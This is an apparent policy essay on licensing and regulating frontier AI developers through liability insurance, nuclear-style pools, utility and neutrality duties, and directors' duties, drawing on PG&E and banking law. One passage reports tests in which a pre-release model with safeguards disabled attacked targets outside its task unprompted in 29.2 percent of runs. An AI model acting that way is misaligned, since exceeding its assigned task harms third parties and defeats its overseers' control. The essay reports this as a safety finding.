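A hypothetical developer has $50 billion of equity, all of which it would lose in bankruptcy. Its systems have a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs $400 billion. A precaution costing $0.6 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.25 percent.

| Billions of dollars a year | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | 2.0 | 0.25 |
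| Expected loss with it | 1.0 | 0.125 |
| Saving | 1.0 | 0.125 |
| Saving minus the $0.6 billion cost | +0.4 | −0.475 |

Society should want the precaution, but it isn't worth the money to the company. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company stood to lose at least $240 billion, nearly five times its equity, because 0.25 percent of $240 billion is $0.6 billion.

Even a company able to pay the full $400 billion might refuse to take the precaution. If victims had only an even chance of tracing the accident to the developer and winning in court, the precaution would save the company just $0.5 billion a year on average, still less than it costs.

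Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay what a court might order. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered which AI companies could survive an unexpected liability of about $20 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, with net assets in the hundreds of billions each. He thought the smaller start-ups probably could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise more money. Anthropic was then valued at about $60 billion. Its valuation has since risen, so its owners have far more to lose and a stronger reason to be careful. But a high valuation doesn't guarantee that victims would get paid. Investors might sell as soon as they heard about an accident, and the company would then have trouble raising money just when it needed it.

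### Capital, compulsory insurance and a common pool

A capital rule would require the hypothetical developer to hold $240 billion of equity. Its owners would then bear enough of the loss to want the precaution, and no insurer would have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. However, few companies could raise that much, and a smaller developer with safer models might have to leave the market.

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay each year for the risk of a future loss. The developer can pay $50 billion of a $400 billion accident, so it needs cover for the other $350 billion. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be 0.5 percent of that, or $1.75 billion a year. Suppose the insurer halves the premium if the developer takes the precaution. The developer then saves $0.875 billion on the premium and $0.125 billion on its own expected loss. The total of $1 billion equals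 what society saves, so the developer takes the precaution. With a flat premium, it would save only the $0.125 billion and would again do nothing.

Trout notes that economic theory does not clearly favor either requiring companies to hold assets or requiring them to buy insurance. Holding assets may work better where a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance where it mainly controls the size of the damage. He cites some evidence that compulsory insurance helps in practice, from Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling, which found that environmental outcomes improved after Texas made producers post bonds.

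The difficulty for AI is the scale of the potential losses. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover one company for no more than about $20 billion. If the invented developer bought that much coverage, the precaution would save it $0.175 billion a year in total, less than a third of what the precaution costs.

The American nuclear industry faced the same shortage in the 1950s, and Congress eventually added a pool. The Price–Anderson Act became law in September 1957. It encouraged private investment by capping what a plant's owner could owe the public after an accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every owner in the country contributes up to $158 million for each of its reactors. The Congressional Research Service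 (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, so the pool would provide $15 billion, for a total of $15.5 billion. A possible 5 percent surcharge would bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full contributions would take over six years.

Reactor owners have a reason to watch one another because they all pay for one another's accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. But the maximum contribution to the pool is the same for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one, so the pool has the same problem as deposit insurance with a flat premium.

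The cap also puts victims at risk of not being fully compensated. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that limiting what a company owes does not reduce the harm. In 2016 the Japanese government expected compensation for the Fukushima disaster to cost 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, which is more than four times the American cap. For losses above the cap, American victims would depend on Congress to approve more money.

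Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the nuclear model for frontier developers, with compulsory insurance and liability that is strict, exclusive and limited. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or work out which of several companies to sue, but the developer's liability would be capped. The rules would also apply to near misses, meaning events that could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Trout says this would not replace regulation.

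A pool would be much harder to build with so few frontier developers. Five of them would have to contribute $3 billion each to match the $15 billion from 95 reactors. A $400 billion accident would require $80 billion from each, more than the invented company's equity. The accident might also frighten investors away from the whole industry, leaving the other four developers short of money when their contributions fell due.

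In his 2025 article, Trout recommends that the major developers share a single specialised insurer, which would cover only catastrophic risks and which they would ideally own together. It would have no competitors offering lower prices and easier terms. He would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary, because the risk would stay within the company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could profit from compulsory insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

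Broadband Breakfast lists fees, a tax and civil penalties among the terms of Jayapal's charter, but no bank-style requirement to hold capital or buy insurance.

### The insurance available in 2026

No insurer sells enough cover for a catastrophe. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, limits a policy for AI errors to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. That is one eight-thousandth of the cost of the hypothetical accident. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

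Anthropic similarly warned prospective shareholders that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the warning from the company's registration statement.

Insurers are also removing AI from ordinary policies. Standard wording that took effect in January 2026 lets them exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general business cover, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that the exclusions are a "backward step".

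Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once as well as the size of a single claim. AI Central's *The coverage gap* relays the view of Kevin Kalinich of Aon, another large broker, that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. A fault in a model that thousands of companies use could be harder to absorb. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each and expects 1 percent of them to claim the full amount in a normal year, so it needs about $100 million to pay them. If all 10,000 rely on the same model and one faulty update causes each of them to claim the full amount, the insurer needs $10 billion that week.

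Small policies can still make AI safer. The Journal report says that insurers often test a system in simulations before covering it, which amounts to an outside audit, and brokers expect insurers to demand safeguards. But Trout lists cases in other industries where insurers underpriced risks to win customers or helped them hide information. A policy may also exclude the most important risks. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose and others that exclude systems the customer can't explain. Anthropic admits that developers can't fully control any given output of their models, so a frontier developer could pay for such a policy and get very little coverage.

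Some industry officials want the government to guarantee developers' liabilities. That would give AI developers a guarantee like the one banks have, and the public could fairly demand bank-like conditions in return. It would also create the same moral hazard, because the government would have to set premiums for a kind of accident that has no useful claims history. If it charged every developer the same premium, it would repeat the mistake of flat-rate deposit insurance, which Congress corrected in 1991.

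### Harm that no fund can repair

Compensation works when money can replace what someone has lost. An insurance payment can rebuild a burnt house, but it cannot retrieve model weights that strangers have copied onto thousands of computers, or bring back people who died in an epidemic that a model helped to start. If a catastrophe caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. Trout accepts that private insurers cannot cover risks to human survival, although he expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce those risks too.

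A charge could influence developers before a disaster, even if the money would be useless after one. Trout suggests that the government could collect premiums for uninsurable disasters as a kind of tax on risk and spend them on safety. But officials would have to set the rate. Suppose they value a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, and multiply that by 8 billion people. If they think a developer has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone this year, it owes $80 billion. At one in 100,000, it owes $800 billion and presumably closes. No test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the government would be using a guess to decide whether the company could continue.

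Officials would do better to decide directly whether a system is safe enough to run, and to have the power to stop it. Stopping may be expensive too. The Common Dreams article says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which it can't cancel. A company with those commitments needs revenue even when its safety researchers want a pause. The article therefore proposes that the licence include a power to pause training or deployment, which no computing contract could override.

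## Public-utility duties and whether they fit AI models

Utility law is mostly meant to keep a service running, not to pause it. An electricity company needs a licence, like a bank, but its main duty is to supply everyone in its territory at prices the state approves. Several scholars want AI companies to owe their customers similar duties. Legislatures created the utility duties to protect customers from a powerful supplier, not to protect the public from a dangerous product.

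### From grain elevators to milk

In the 1870s much of the Midwest's grain passed through Chicago, where nine firms controlled the tall warehouses, called elevators, that stored it. The firms set their prices jointly. Illinois capped the storage charge and required every operator to hold a licence, which a court could revoke. Ira Munn and his partner ran an elevator without a licence and charged more than the cap. After a court fined them $100, they argued that the state had deprived them of property without due process of law. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two on 1 March 1877, according to a case summary from Oxford University Press.

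In *Munn v. Illinois*, the U.S. Supreme Court took its rule from Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who wrote that private property "affected with a public interest" is no longer a purely private matter. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that an owner who puts property to a use that affects the public gives the public an interest in it and must accept public control while that use lasts. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Munn vs Illinois*, he also relied on custom, since legislatures were already regulating prices when the country adopted the Fourteenth Amendment.

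Under Waite's reasoning, an owner can escape control by ending the public use. That reasoning therefore fits a developer that sells access to its models better than one that keeps its most capable model for its own research, although thieves could steal a model from either.

Courts then had to decide which businesses were "affected with a public interest". In 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld New York's cap on grain charges in *Budd v. New York*, but in the 1920s it refused to let states regulate the price of theatre tickets or the fees of employment agencies. The closest case to a modern licensing dispute is *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma had required anyone opening an ice plant to show that the public needed another one, and the Court struck the law down because it considered ice an ordinary business.

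Two years later the Court gave up sorting businesses in this way. New York had set a minimum price of nine cents a quart for milk. Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts and a loaf of bread for 18 cents, the minimum price for the milk alone. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934) the Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. *Common Carriage's Domain* (Yoo, 2018) quotes the Court's conclusion that "there is no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest".

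Since *Nebbia*, a state can generally control prices or market entry if it has a rational reason. So Congress would not have to prove that a language model resembles a traditionally regulated business such as a grain elevator, though the free-speech limits on an AI licence would still apply.

The disadvantage is that the old phrase no longer helps a legislature decide which duties to impose. Calling AI companies "common carriers", the traditional term for businesses that carry goods, passengers or messages for the public, doesn't help much either. Reid's *Uncommon Carriage* (2024) argues that there is no broadly applicable law of common carriage, only separate regimes that grew up around particular technologies. A legislature therefore needs to justify each duty separately.

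### What a utility owes its customers

Before an electricity company builds a major power line or enters a new territory, it usually needs a certificate of public convenience and necessity. To get one, it has to show a state commission that it has the money and skill to do the job and that the public needs the service. Existing suppliers can object that the service isn't needed.

Requiring applicants to show that a new service is needed makes some sense for power lines, because customers would otherwise have to pay for two sets of poles on the same street. In industries that could support competition, this requirement mostly kept competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board began certifying American airlines in 1938 and admitted no new major carrier for about forty years. An AI regulator should test whether a developer is fit to hold a licence, without considering need. Otherwise the largest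 developers would oppose new applicants at every hearing by arguing that the country already had enough AI.

Once a utility has its certificate, it has a duty to serve anyone in its territory who meets the published terms. It usually can't abandon a town without the commission's permission. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) notes that English courts have imposed a similar duty on inns since at least the fourteenth century.

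Nondiscrimination stops the company from favouring some customers over others without good reason. It doesn't require one price for everyone. A factory that takes power at high voltage can pay less per unit than a household because it costs less to supply, but two factories with the same needs should pay the same. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) explain in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that companies traditionally had to file their prices in a public schedule called a tariff, which made secret favours harder.

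Rates also have to be "just and reasonable". Without that rule, a company could obey the duty to serve by offering electricity to everyone at a price nobody could pay.

### How a commission sets the price

The usual method starts with how much money the company may collect in a year:

**Allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + tax + (allowed return × rate base)**

The rate base is roughly what investors have put into plant and equipment, less what customers have already paid back through depreciation. Suppose a company has operating costs of $4 billion, depreciation of $2 billion, taxes of $1 billion and a rate base of $30 billion. If the commission allows a return of 9 percent, investors get $2.7 billion and the company may collect $9.7 billion in total. If it expects to sell 97 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

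The commission can leave spending it considers wasteful out of the rates it sets, but those rates must still allow the company an adequate return. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court said that the return should be high enough for a utility to maintain its credit and attract capital.

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that this method can reward a company for buying more equipment. The company passes operating costs through to customers without profit, but it earns the allowed return on every dollar of equipment. If that return is 9 percent and investors would accept 7, a company with $30 billion of equipment earns 2 percentage points more than it needs to, or $600 million a year. Building another $10 billion of equipment raises the surplus to $800 million.

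Suppose an engineer finds that better software costing $100 million a year would make the new equipment unnecessary. Customers would save at least $800 million a year, because they would pay for the software instead of a $900 million return on the equipment. But the company would give up $200 million of surplus, so it would rather build the equipment.

Averch and Johnson's model gives the size of the distortion. Call the allowed return *s* and the true cost of capital *r*. The company chooses equipment as if capital cost only

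*r* − λ(*s* − *r*) / (1 − λ),

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the company would make if the commission let it earn one more dollar. With *s* at 9 percent, *r* at 7 percent and λ at 0.5, the company treats capital that costs 7 percent as if it cost 5. If the allowed return fell below the cost of capital, investors would lose money on each new plant and the company would try to avoid building.

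Economists who tested the theory on American power companies in the 1970s got mixed results. Commissions can also limit the damage by refusing a project before the company builds it.

For an AI developer, most of the equipment would be computer chips and the data centres that house them. If a commission used this formula and set the return generously, it would pay developers to accumulate computing capacity, which licensing proposals use as a warning sign of dangerous models. The commission could leave training equipment out of the rate base, but the chips that answer customers' questions can often help train the next model too, even on the same day. Anyone who wants licensing mainly to restrain developers has reason to be wary of regulating prices this way.

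### What else a company may own

Structural separation prohibits a firm in one line of business from owning firms in certain others. Narechania and Sitaraman's main historical example is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, barred railways from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Without this rule, a railway that owned a coal mine could have charged rival mines more or left their coal waiting in the yard.

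American law also separates banking from commerce. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which Congress tightened in 1970, a company that controls a bank must generally confine itself to banking and closely related business. A carmaker that owned a bank might lend cheaply to its own dealers and refuse loans to a competitor's. It might also make the bank lend to it in a bad year, exposing the deposit insurance fund to the carmaker's risks. Industrial banks are an exception, and commercial companies may own them.

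Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the AI models and applications that run on it. Cloud companies would sell computing power to any customer, as an electricity company sells electricity, and would have no model of their own to favour. Jayapal's charter framework would also stop a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems.

Separation is easier to enforce than nondiscrimination, because an official can look up who owns what but may struggle to prove that a cloud company gave its own model faster machines. Separation can also be expensive. Yoo cites a survey of the economic evidence that found that companies combining successive stages of production benefit consumers as well as themselves in most circumstances. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that combining chips and cloud computing might be beneficial and would not necessarily separate the two.

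### Windsurf and the case for neutrality

The best-known AI dispute of this kind involved Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool let users choose among models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice before ending the start-up's direct access to some Claude models.

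A spokesperson said that Anthropic was prioritizing sustainable partnerships. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said more bluntly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a competing product, Claude Code. Some frustrated customers left Windsurf, and OpenAI's purchase of the company never went through.

Ramzanali and Rajan use the case to argue for a neutrality rule. A developer that sells access to its models could not unreasonably discriminate between similarly situated customers in price, speed or quality, and would have to apply the same standard to its own products and investments. It could still sell a fast service and a slow one at different prices, but it could not charge customers for switching to another model or use confidential information from a customer's app to build a competing app. The rule could be a licence condition, but an ordinary statute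 would work as well.

The case for such a rule depends partly on how concentrated the market is. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. The estimates come from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic. Narechania and Sitaraman add that ordinary competition law works too slowly, because a start-up can go out of business years before a court decides that it was treated unfairly. A start-up may also be afraid to sue the company that supplies its model.

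They reject the objection that AI changes too quickly to regulate. The products change, but the industry's basic structure of chips, cloud computing, models and applications has been fairly stable. Waiting is also risky because of what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma: officials know little about a technology while it is new, and by the time they understand it, the companies may be powerful enough to block any rules.

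In *Public Utility for What?*, Cohen supports wider access to computing but thinks the utility model covers only part of the problem. Utility commissions focused on who got electricity and at what price, and largely left companies to decide whether to burn coal or build dams. Congress had to pass separate laws, such as the Clean Air Act, to limit pollution.

Cohen sees a similar gap in AI, where training data plays the role of fuel. Much of it comes from online platforms designed to collect personal data and hold people's attention, and she thinks this explains some of the false and antisocial output of models. A nondiscrimination rule would give everybody equal access to a model without improving its training data. She therefore wants companies to disclose much more about their datasets. An AI licence would need separate conditions on training data, just as power stations needed pollution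 limits.

### Where common carriage works

Yoo, writing about broadband internet, lists five conditions under which common carriage works best. The last column of the table extends his test to AI.

| Condition | Electricity | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The product is a commodity | A kilowatt-hour is the same from any power station | Models differ in accuracy, speed and what they refuse to do |
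| Connections are simple | A plug and a meter | Exchanging text with a model is simple; letting it work inside a company's systems isn't |
| The technology is stable and uniform | Power lines change slowly | Developers keep replacing their models |
| The network is complete | Mostly | Developers are still building data centres |
| Each firm's demand is steady | Fairly predictable | OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023 and 27 percent in 2025 |

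AI partly meets the condition of simple connections but does badly on the others. These failures matter because regulators need a standard product to compare prices. If a developer charges one customer more than another, an official has to decide whether both are buying the same thing, and may have to decide again when a new model comes out a few months later.

Price limits are also easy to evade when quality can change. When American regulators limited the price of basic cable television, Yoo reports, bills fell but the channels got worse, and the quality-adjusted price rose. An AI company could respond to a price cap by quietly using a smaller model or giving it less time for each answer. It might also cut the staff who monitor for misuse, since customers would be unlikely to notice.

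Yoo's strongest argument against a simple neutrality rule is that nondiscrimination doesn't achieve much without price regulation. Suppose customers pay $100 a month for a coding tool. For each customer, running the model costs its developer $20, and everything else costs a toolmaker $50. The developer charges every toolmaker $60 for the model, including its own coding division. An independent toolmaker now spends $110 and loses $10 on each customer. The developer's own division also loses $10 on paper, but the company as a whole collects $100 and spends $70, so it drives out its competitors while charging everyone the same price.

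Ramzanali and Rajan's sample law would require developers to publish their prices but would not set them. Publishing prices might even help a few large developers keep them high, since each could see at once when another offered a discount. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that equal treatment sometimes requires price regulation as well, but regulating prices would bring back the problems of the rate formula.

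Competition further weakens the case for utility duties. A household can't easily switch to another set of power lines, whereas Windsurf's users could choose among more than 20 models. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even a brief lead can harm a start-up that depends on the best model during that time. That is a fair reason to forbid the most blatant favouritism, but it doesn't justify a full duty to serve or a commission that sets prices, at least while several developers offer comparable models.

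### Equal access to a dangerous capability

Fair access and safety are separate aims, even though a utility commission may enforce both. An access duty limits when a company may refuse a customer, but a safety duty sometimes requires it to refuse. A pure nondiscrimination rule would let a developer sell instructions for making a nerve agent, as long as it sold them to everyone at the same published price.

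OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates how the two might conflict. On 1 September the company said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety framework. It said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and it planned to widen access to the stronger functions through a programme called Daybreak.

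The caution was reasonable. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported on simulated tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked. But the restriction also hinders defenders. A hospital's security team, for example, might want the full version to find weaknesses before criminals do.

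Under an unqualified duty to serve, OpenAI would have to supply the hospital and probably also the criminals, if they paid on time and didn't reveal their plans. Ramzanali and Rajan's more careful neutrality rule bars discrimination over which versions of a model customers can get, but only when the customers are similarly situated and the discrimination is unjust or unreasonable. OpenAI could argue that a tester it has vetted is in a different situation from an anonymous subscriber. It would find it much harder to justify giving the full version to a security start-up in which it had invested while refusing an equally careful competitor.

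The sample law is clearly meant to let developers refuse customers for security reasons, but its wording needs repair. Read literally, the relevant clause means only that the law does not *require* a developer to protect against malicious activity. It should state that a developer may refuse or restrict service to provide that protection. A nearby clause protects a developer complying in good faith with another law. That clause would cover a restriction on Astra's cyber functions if a licence ordered OpenAI to impose it, but a restriction OpenAI chose for itself would be easier to challenge.

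This dispute has already arisen over rail shipments of chlorine, a poisonous gas that water companies use as a disinfectant. Union Pacific did not want to carry it from Utah, past large cities, to customers in Texas and Louisiana who could buy it closer to home. In 2009 the federal Surface Transportation Board ruled that the railway had to quote a price. Other agencies had already set safety rules for such shipments, and a common carrier could not refuse them merely because it considered the risk too high.

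The chlorine ruling shows how a duty to serve can prevent a company from being more cautious than the official safety standard requires. Chlorine regulators had decades of accidents to learn from, but AI regulators don't, and a developer may learn that a model is dangerous months before any rule addresses the danger. A licence should therefore let a developer restrict a capability on reasonable safety grounds even when no rule requires it.

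To prevent abuse of that freedom, the developer should have to publish its criteria for access and apply them to its own subsidiaries and the companies it invests in. A customer that was refused access could then ask the licensing agency for a quick review, and the agency would keep sensitive evidence confidential. The hospital might get access within days, and the agency could find out whether the developer had used safety as an excuse to hurt a competitor.

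### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million people in California. It had a licence, extensive safety duties and a regulator that approved its prices when one of its gas pipelines exploded on 9 September 2010 in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. Federal investigators found a defective weld in pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. PG&E had wrongly recorded the pipe as seamless, so nobody had been looking for a bad seam.

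Price regulation had not ensured that the company spent the money meant for safety on safety. An audit for the state commission found that over more than a decade PG&E had spent tens of millions of dollars less on maintaining its gas transmission system than it had collected from customers for that purpose. Under the usual method, a company that spends less than the commission forecast can keep the difference until the next price review. The investigators also criticised the commission for failing to notice the company's weaknesses. In 2014 PG&E released emails showing its executives privately lobbying commission officials over who would judge one of its cases.

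The commission imposed penalties of $1.6 billion on PG&E in 2015. The next year a federal jury convicted the company of five pipeline safety crimes and of obstructing the investigation. The judge fined it $3 million, the legal maximum, and put it on probation for five years with an outside monitor.

PG&E was still on probation on 8 November 2018, when a worn metal hook broke on one of its transmission towers and dropped a live power line. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The line was almost a century old, and state investigators found that nobody had climbed that tower to inspect it since at least 2001. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later. In June 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The criminal fine was about $3.5 million, and no executive went to prison.

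A few weeks before the Camp Fire, PG&E began cutting off power in dry, windy weather to keep its lines from starting fires. It expanded the practice after the fire, and in October 2019 it blacked out more than 700,000 homes and businesses at once. Its website crashed, and it failed to warn some customers who relied on electric medical equipment. The commission later penalised the company $106 million for how it handled that month's shutoffs. An AI developer that abruptly withdrew a model from hospitals and emergency services could cause similar trouble, so a licence that requires an emergency shutdown should also require a plan for the customers who would lose service.

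In July 2019, California passed AB 1054, a law that created an annual safety certificate for electricity companies. To get one, a company needs an approved plan for preventing wildfires and a board committee with relevant safety experience. It must also tie executive pay to safety and report regularly on whether it is carrying out the plan.

The certificate gives the company financial protection if its equipment starts a fire, but the company does not need it to operate. The commission presumes that a company with a valid certificate acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt, which makes it easier for the company to pass the cost on to customers. The law also set up a fund of about $21 billion to pay claims, financed equally by shareholders and customers. A certified company that acted unreasonably has to repay the fund only up to a cap, unless it consciously disregarded safety.

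The certificate gives companies a strong reason to meet its conditions, but these mostly concern plans, committees and pay. PG&E received a new certificate in January 2021. That July a tree touched one of its lines and started the Dixie Fire, which burned almost a million acres. When the probation ended in January 2022, the federal judge overseeing it called the company "a continuing menace to California". An AI certificate on this model would have the same weakness if a developer could qualify by appointing a safety committee and filing a plan, without anyone testing whether its safeguards worked.

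After the Dixie Fire began, PG&E announced that it would bury 10,000 miles of power lines. Buried lines start very few fires, but they add far more to the rate base than the cheaper alternative of insulating the existing wires. Consumer advocates accused the company of choosing the remedy that earned its shareholders the most, as Averch and Johnson would have predicted. PG&E asked to bury about 2,000 miles by the end of 2026. In November 2023 the commission approved 1,230 and told the company to insulate another 778.

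## What a licence changes in directors' duties

No PG&E executive went to prison when the company pleaded guilty. A licence for AI developers could shift more of the risk onto the people in charge. Its conditions would be law, so directors could not knowingly break them for profit and would have to monitor the company's compliance. The licensing statute could also let officials fine, sue or ban individuals. The most ambitious licence would change whose interests directors serve, which banking and utility law have hardly attempted.

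### Breaking a condition for profit

Suppose a licence requires outside tests before each release. The tests take eight weeks, each week of delay costs the developer $100 million in profit, and the fine for skipping them is $50 million, so skipping them would leave the company $750 million better off. If no law required the tests, the business judgment rule would protect any honest decision the directors made about testing. Once the law requires them, a director who knowingly approves skipping them is disloyal to the company, even if its shareholders profit.

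Leo Strine, then a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote in 2011 that directors who knowingly make a Delaware company break the law for profit are not being loyal to it. The case concerned Massey Energy, whose Upper Big Branch coal mine had exploded the year before and killed 29 miners. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, as most large ones do, but not for disloyalty or knowing violations of the law.

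The claim against the directors belongs to the company, and the directors, who usually decide whether the company sues, are unlikely to bring a case against themselves. A shareholder can instead sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, with any money recovered going to the company. In practice, these suits mostly follow disasters. If the untested model never causes an accident, the company has lost nothing and its shareholders have little reason to sue.

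### The duty to monitor

A board might prefer not to ask about breaches of a licence condition, because directors can't knowingly break a condition if nobody tells them about the breach. Delaware law addresses this through a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle accusations that it paid doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for informing them about its legal compliance.

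The leading modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which followed a 2015 listeria outbreak in Blue Bell's ice cream that killed three people. Strine (2019), by then chief justice, set out a shareholder's allegations. Ten tests had found listeria in 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings contained no mention of it. Their only reference to sanitation was a manager's report that an outside audit had gone well. No board committee dealt with food safety, and managers had no duty to send the board safety reports. The court ruled that these allegations, if true, could amount to bad faith, and let the case proceed.

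Blue Bell's directors argued that the company was already subject to food safety rules, that inspectors visited its factories and that managers received the results. Strine replied that such requirements are not usually directed at the board, and that nominal compliance did not show that the board was monitoring anything. Holding a licence would therefore not protect an AI developer's directors if they never asked about safety. A licence could keep directors informed by requiring the agency and any outside evaluators to send their findings to every director.

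The standard is still low because the board only has to try. Courts usually dismiss a suit if the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside auditors, even when the system failed. Duke Energy, an electricity company, spilled coal ash into a North Carolina river in 2014. Its subsidiaries pleaded guilty to nine environmental crimes and paid about $100 million in fines, but the shareholders' suit against the directors failed. The board had received reports on the ash ponds and on what managers were doing about them. Strine dissented because he thought the complaint supported an inference that breaking environmental law was part of Duke's business strategy. So a licence that required a safety committee could give directors a defence without making them more careful.

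A licence would add more to directors' duty to monitor at some companies than at others. Courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risk. Citigroup's directors, for example, defeated a suit over billions of dollars in losses on subprime mortgages. An AI developer's directors might call a model's dangerous abilities a business risk too, but they could hardly say that about a written licence condition. The condition would matter most at companies such as Alphabet and Meta, where AI is one of many businesses. Safety is less obviously central to them than it was to Blue Bell, which made almost nothing but ice cream.

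Shareholders also face procedural obstacles. In the Blue Bell case, the plaintiff had to raise a reasonable doubt about whether eight directors could decide impartially on suing the executives, and the lower court found such doubt about only seven. The Supreme Court added W. J. Rankin, who allegedly owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after him. Since 2025, Texas has made derivative suits like this one much harder by letting listed companies block those brought by shareholders who own less than 3 percent. Tesla quickly adopted that limit, which would be $30 billion of stock in a company worth $1 trillion.

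Even a successful suit does little for the victims. Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million. A similar suit over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The families of the dead had to bring their own claims against the companies.

### Banning bankers

Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), a U.S. banking regulator can itself remove a director or employee from a bank and ban that person from the industry. The ban covers every insured bank and credit union, as well as jobs at the agencies that regulate them.

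According to the FDIC's enforcement manual, *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), the agency must prove misconduct, a harmful effect and culpability. Misconduct includes breaking a law, a written condition or a fiduciary duty, and taking part in an unsafe banking practice. The effect can be loss or other damage to the bank, possible harm to its depositors' interests, or a benefit to the person accused. Culpability means personal dishonesty or a "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness.

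A regulator that wants to ban a banker first serves a notice, and a hearing normally follows 30 to 60 days later. If the banker contests the case and loses, the ban usually takes effect 30 days after the order. If the regulator thinks the bank or its depositors need protection sooner, it can suspend the banker at once, and the banker then has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension.

The best-known recent ban followed the scandal at Wells Fargo, where employees trying to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In January 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty. Federal rules bar banks from paying such penalties for their executives or insuring them against the cost.

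An AI statute could copy most of this procedure, but it would have to change what counts as a harmful effect. An executive might release a model after ignoring two warnings from outside evaluators, and a criminal might then use it to disable hospitals. If the company's sales keep rising, it may have suffered no loss. It has no depositors, and the executive may have gained nothing beyond her salary. The statute should therefore also cover serious danger to people outside the company, such as the hospitals' patients.

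Officials would also have to identify the person responsible. The FDIC tells its staff not to judge culpability by job title alone, because an officer may write a detailed analysis without controlling what the board sees before it votes. Staff should look at what each person knew and did, and whether they ignored warnings from auditors or regulators. At an AI developer, the researcher who wrote an alarming report would be less culpable than the manager who removed it from the board's papers.

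### Suing the directors of a failed bank

When a bank fails, the FDIC usually becomes its receiver and takes over its legal claims, including those against the bank's directors. In the 1980s, many states made it harder to sue directors for carelessness while hundreds of savings institutions were failing. Congress responded in 1989 with a provision now at 12 U.S.C. 1821(k), which lets the FDIC recover damages for gross negligence even where state law would bar the claim.

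The Supreme Court explained how state and federal rules fit together in *Atherton v. FDIC* (1997), a case about the directors and officers of a failed New Jersey savings bank. Federal law sets a minimum, so the FDIC can sue for gross negligence even if a state excuses everything short of bad faith. If the state allows suits for ordinary negligence, the FDIC can use that stricter standard.

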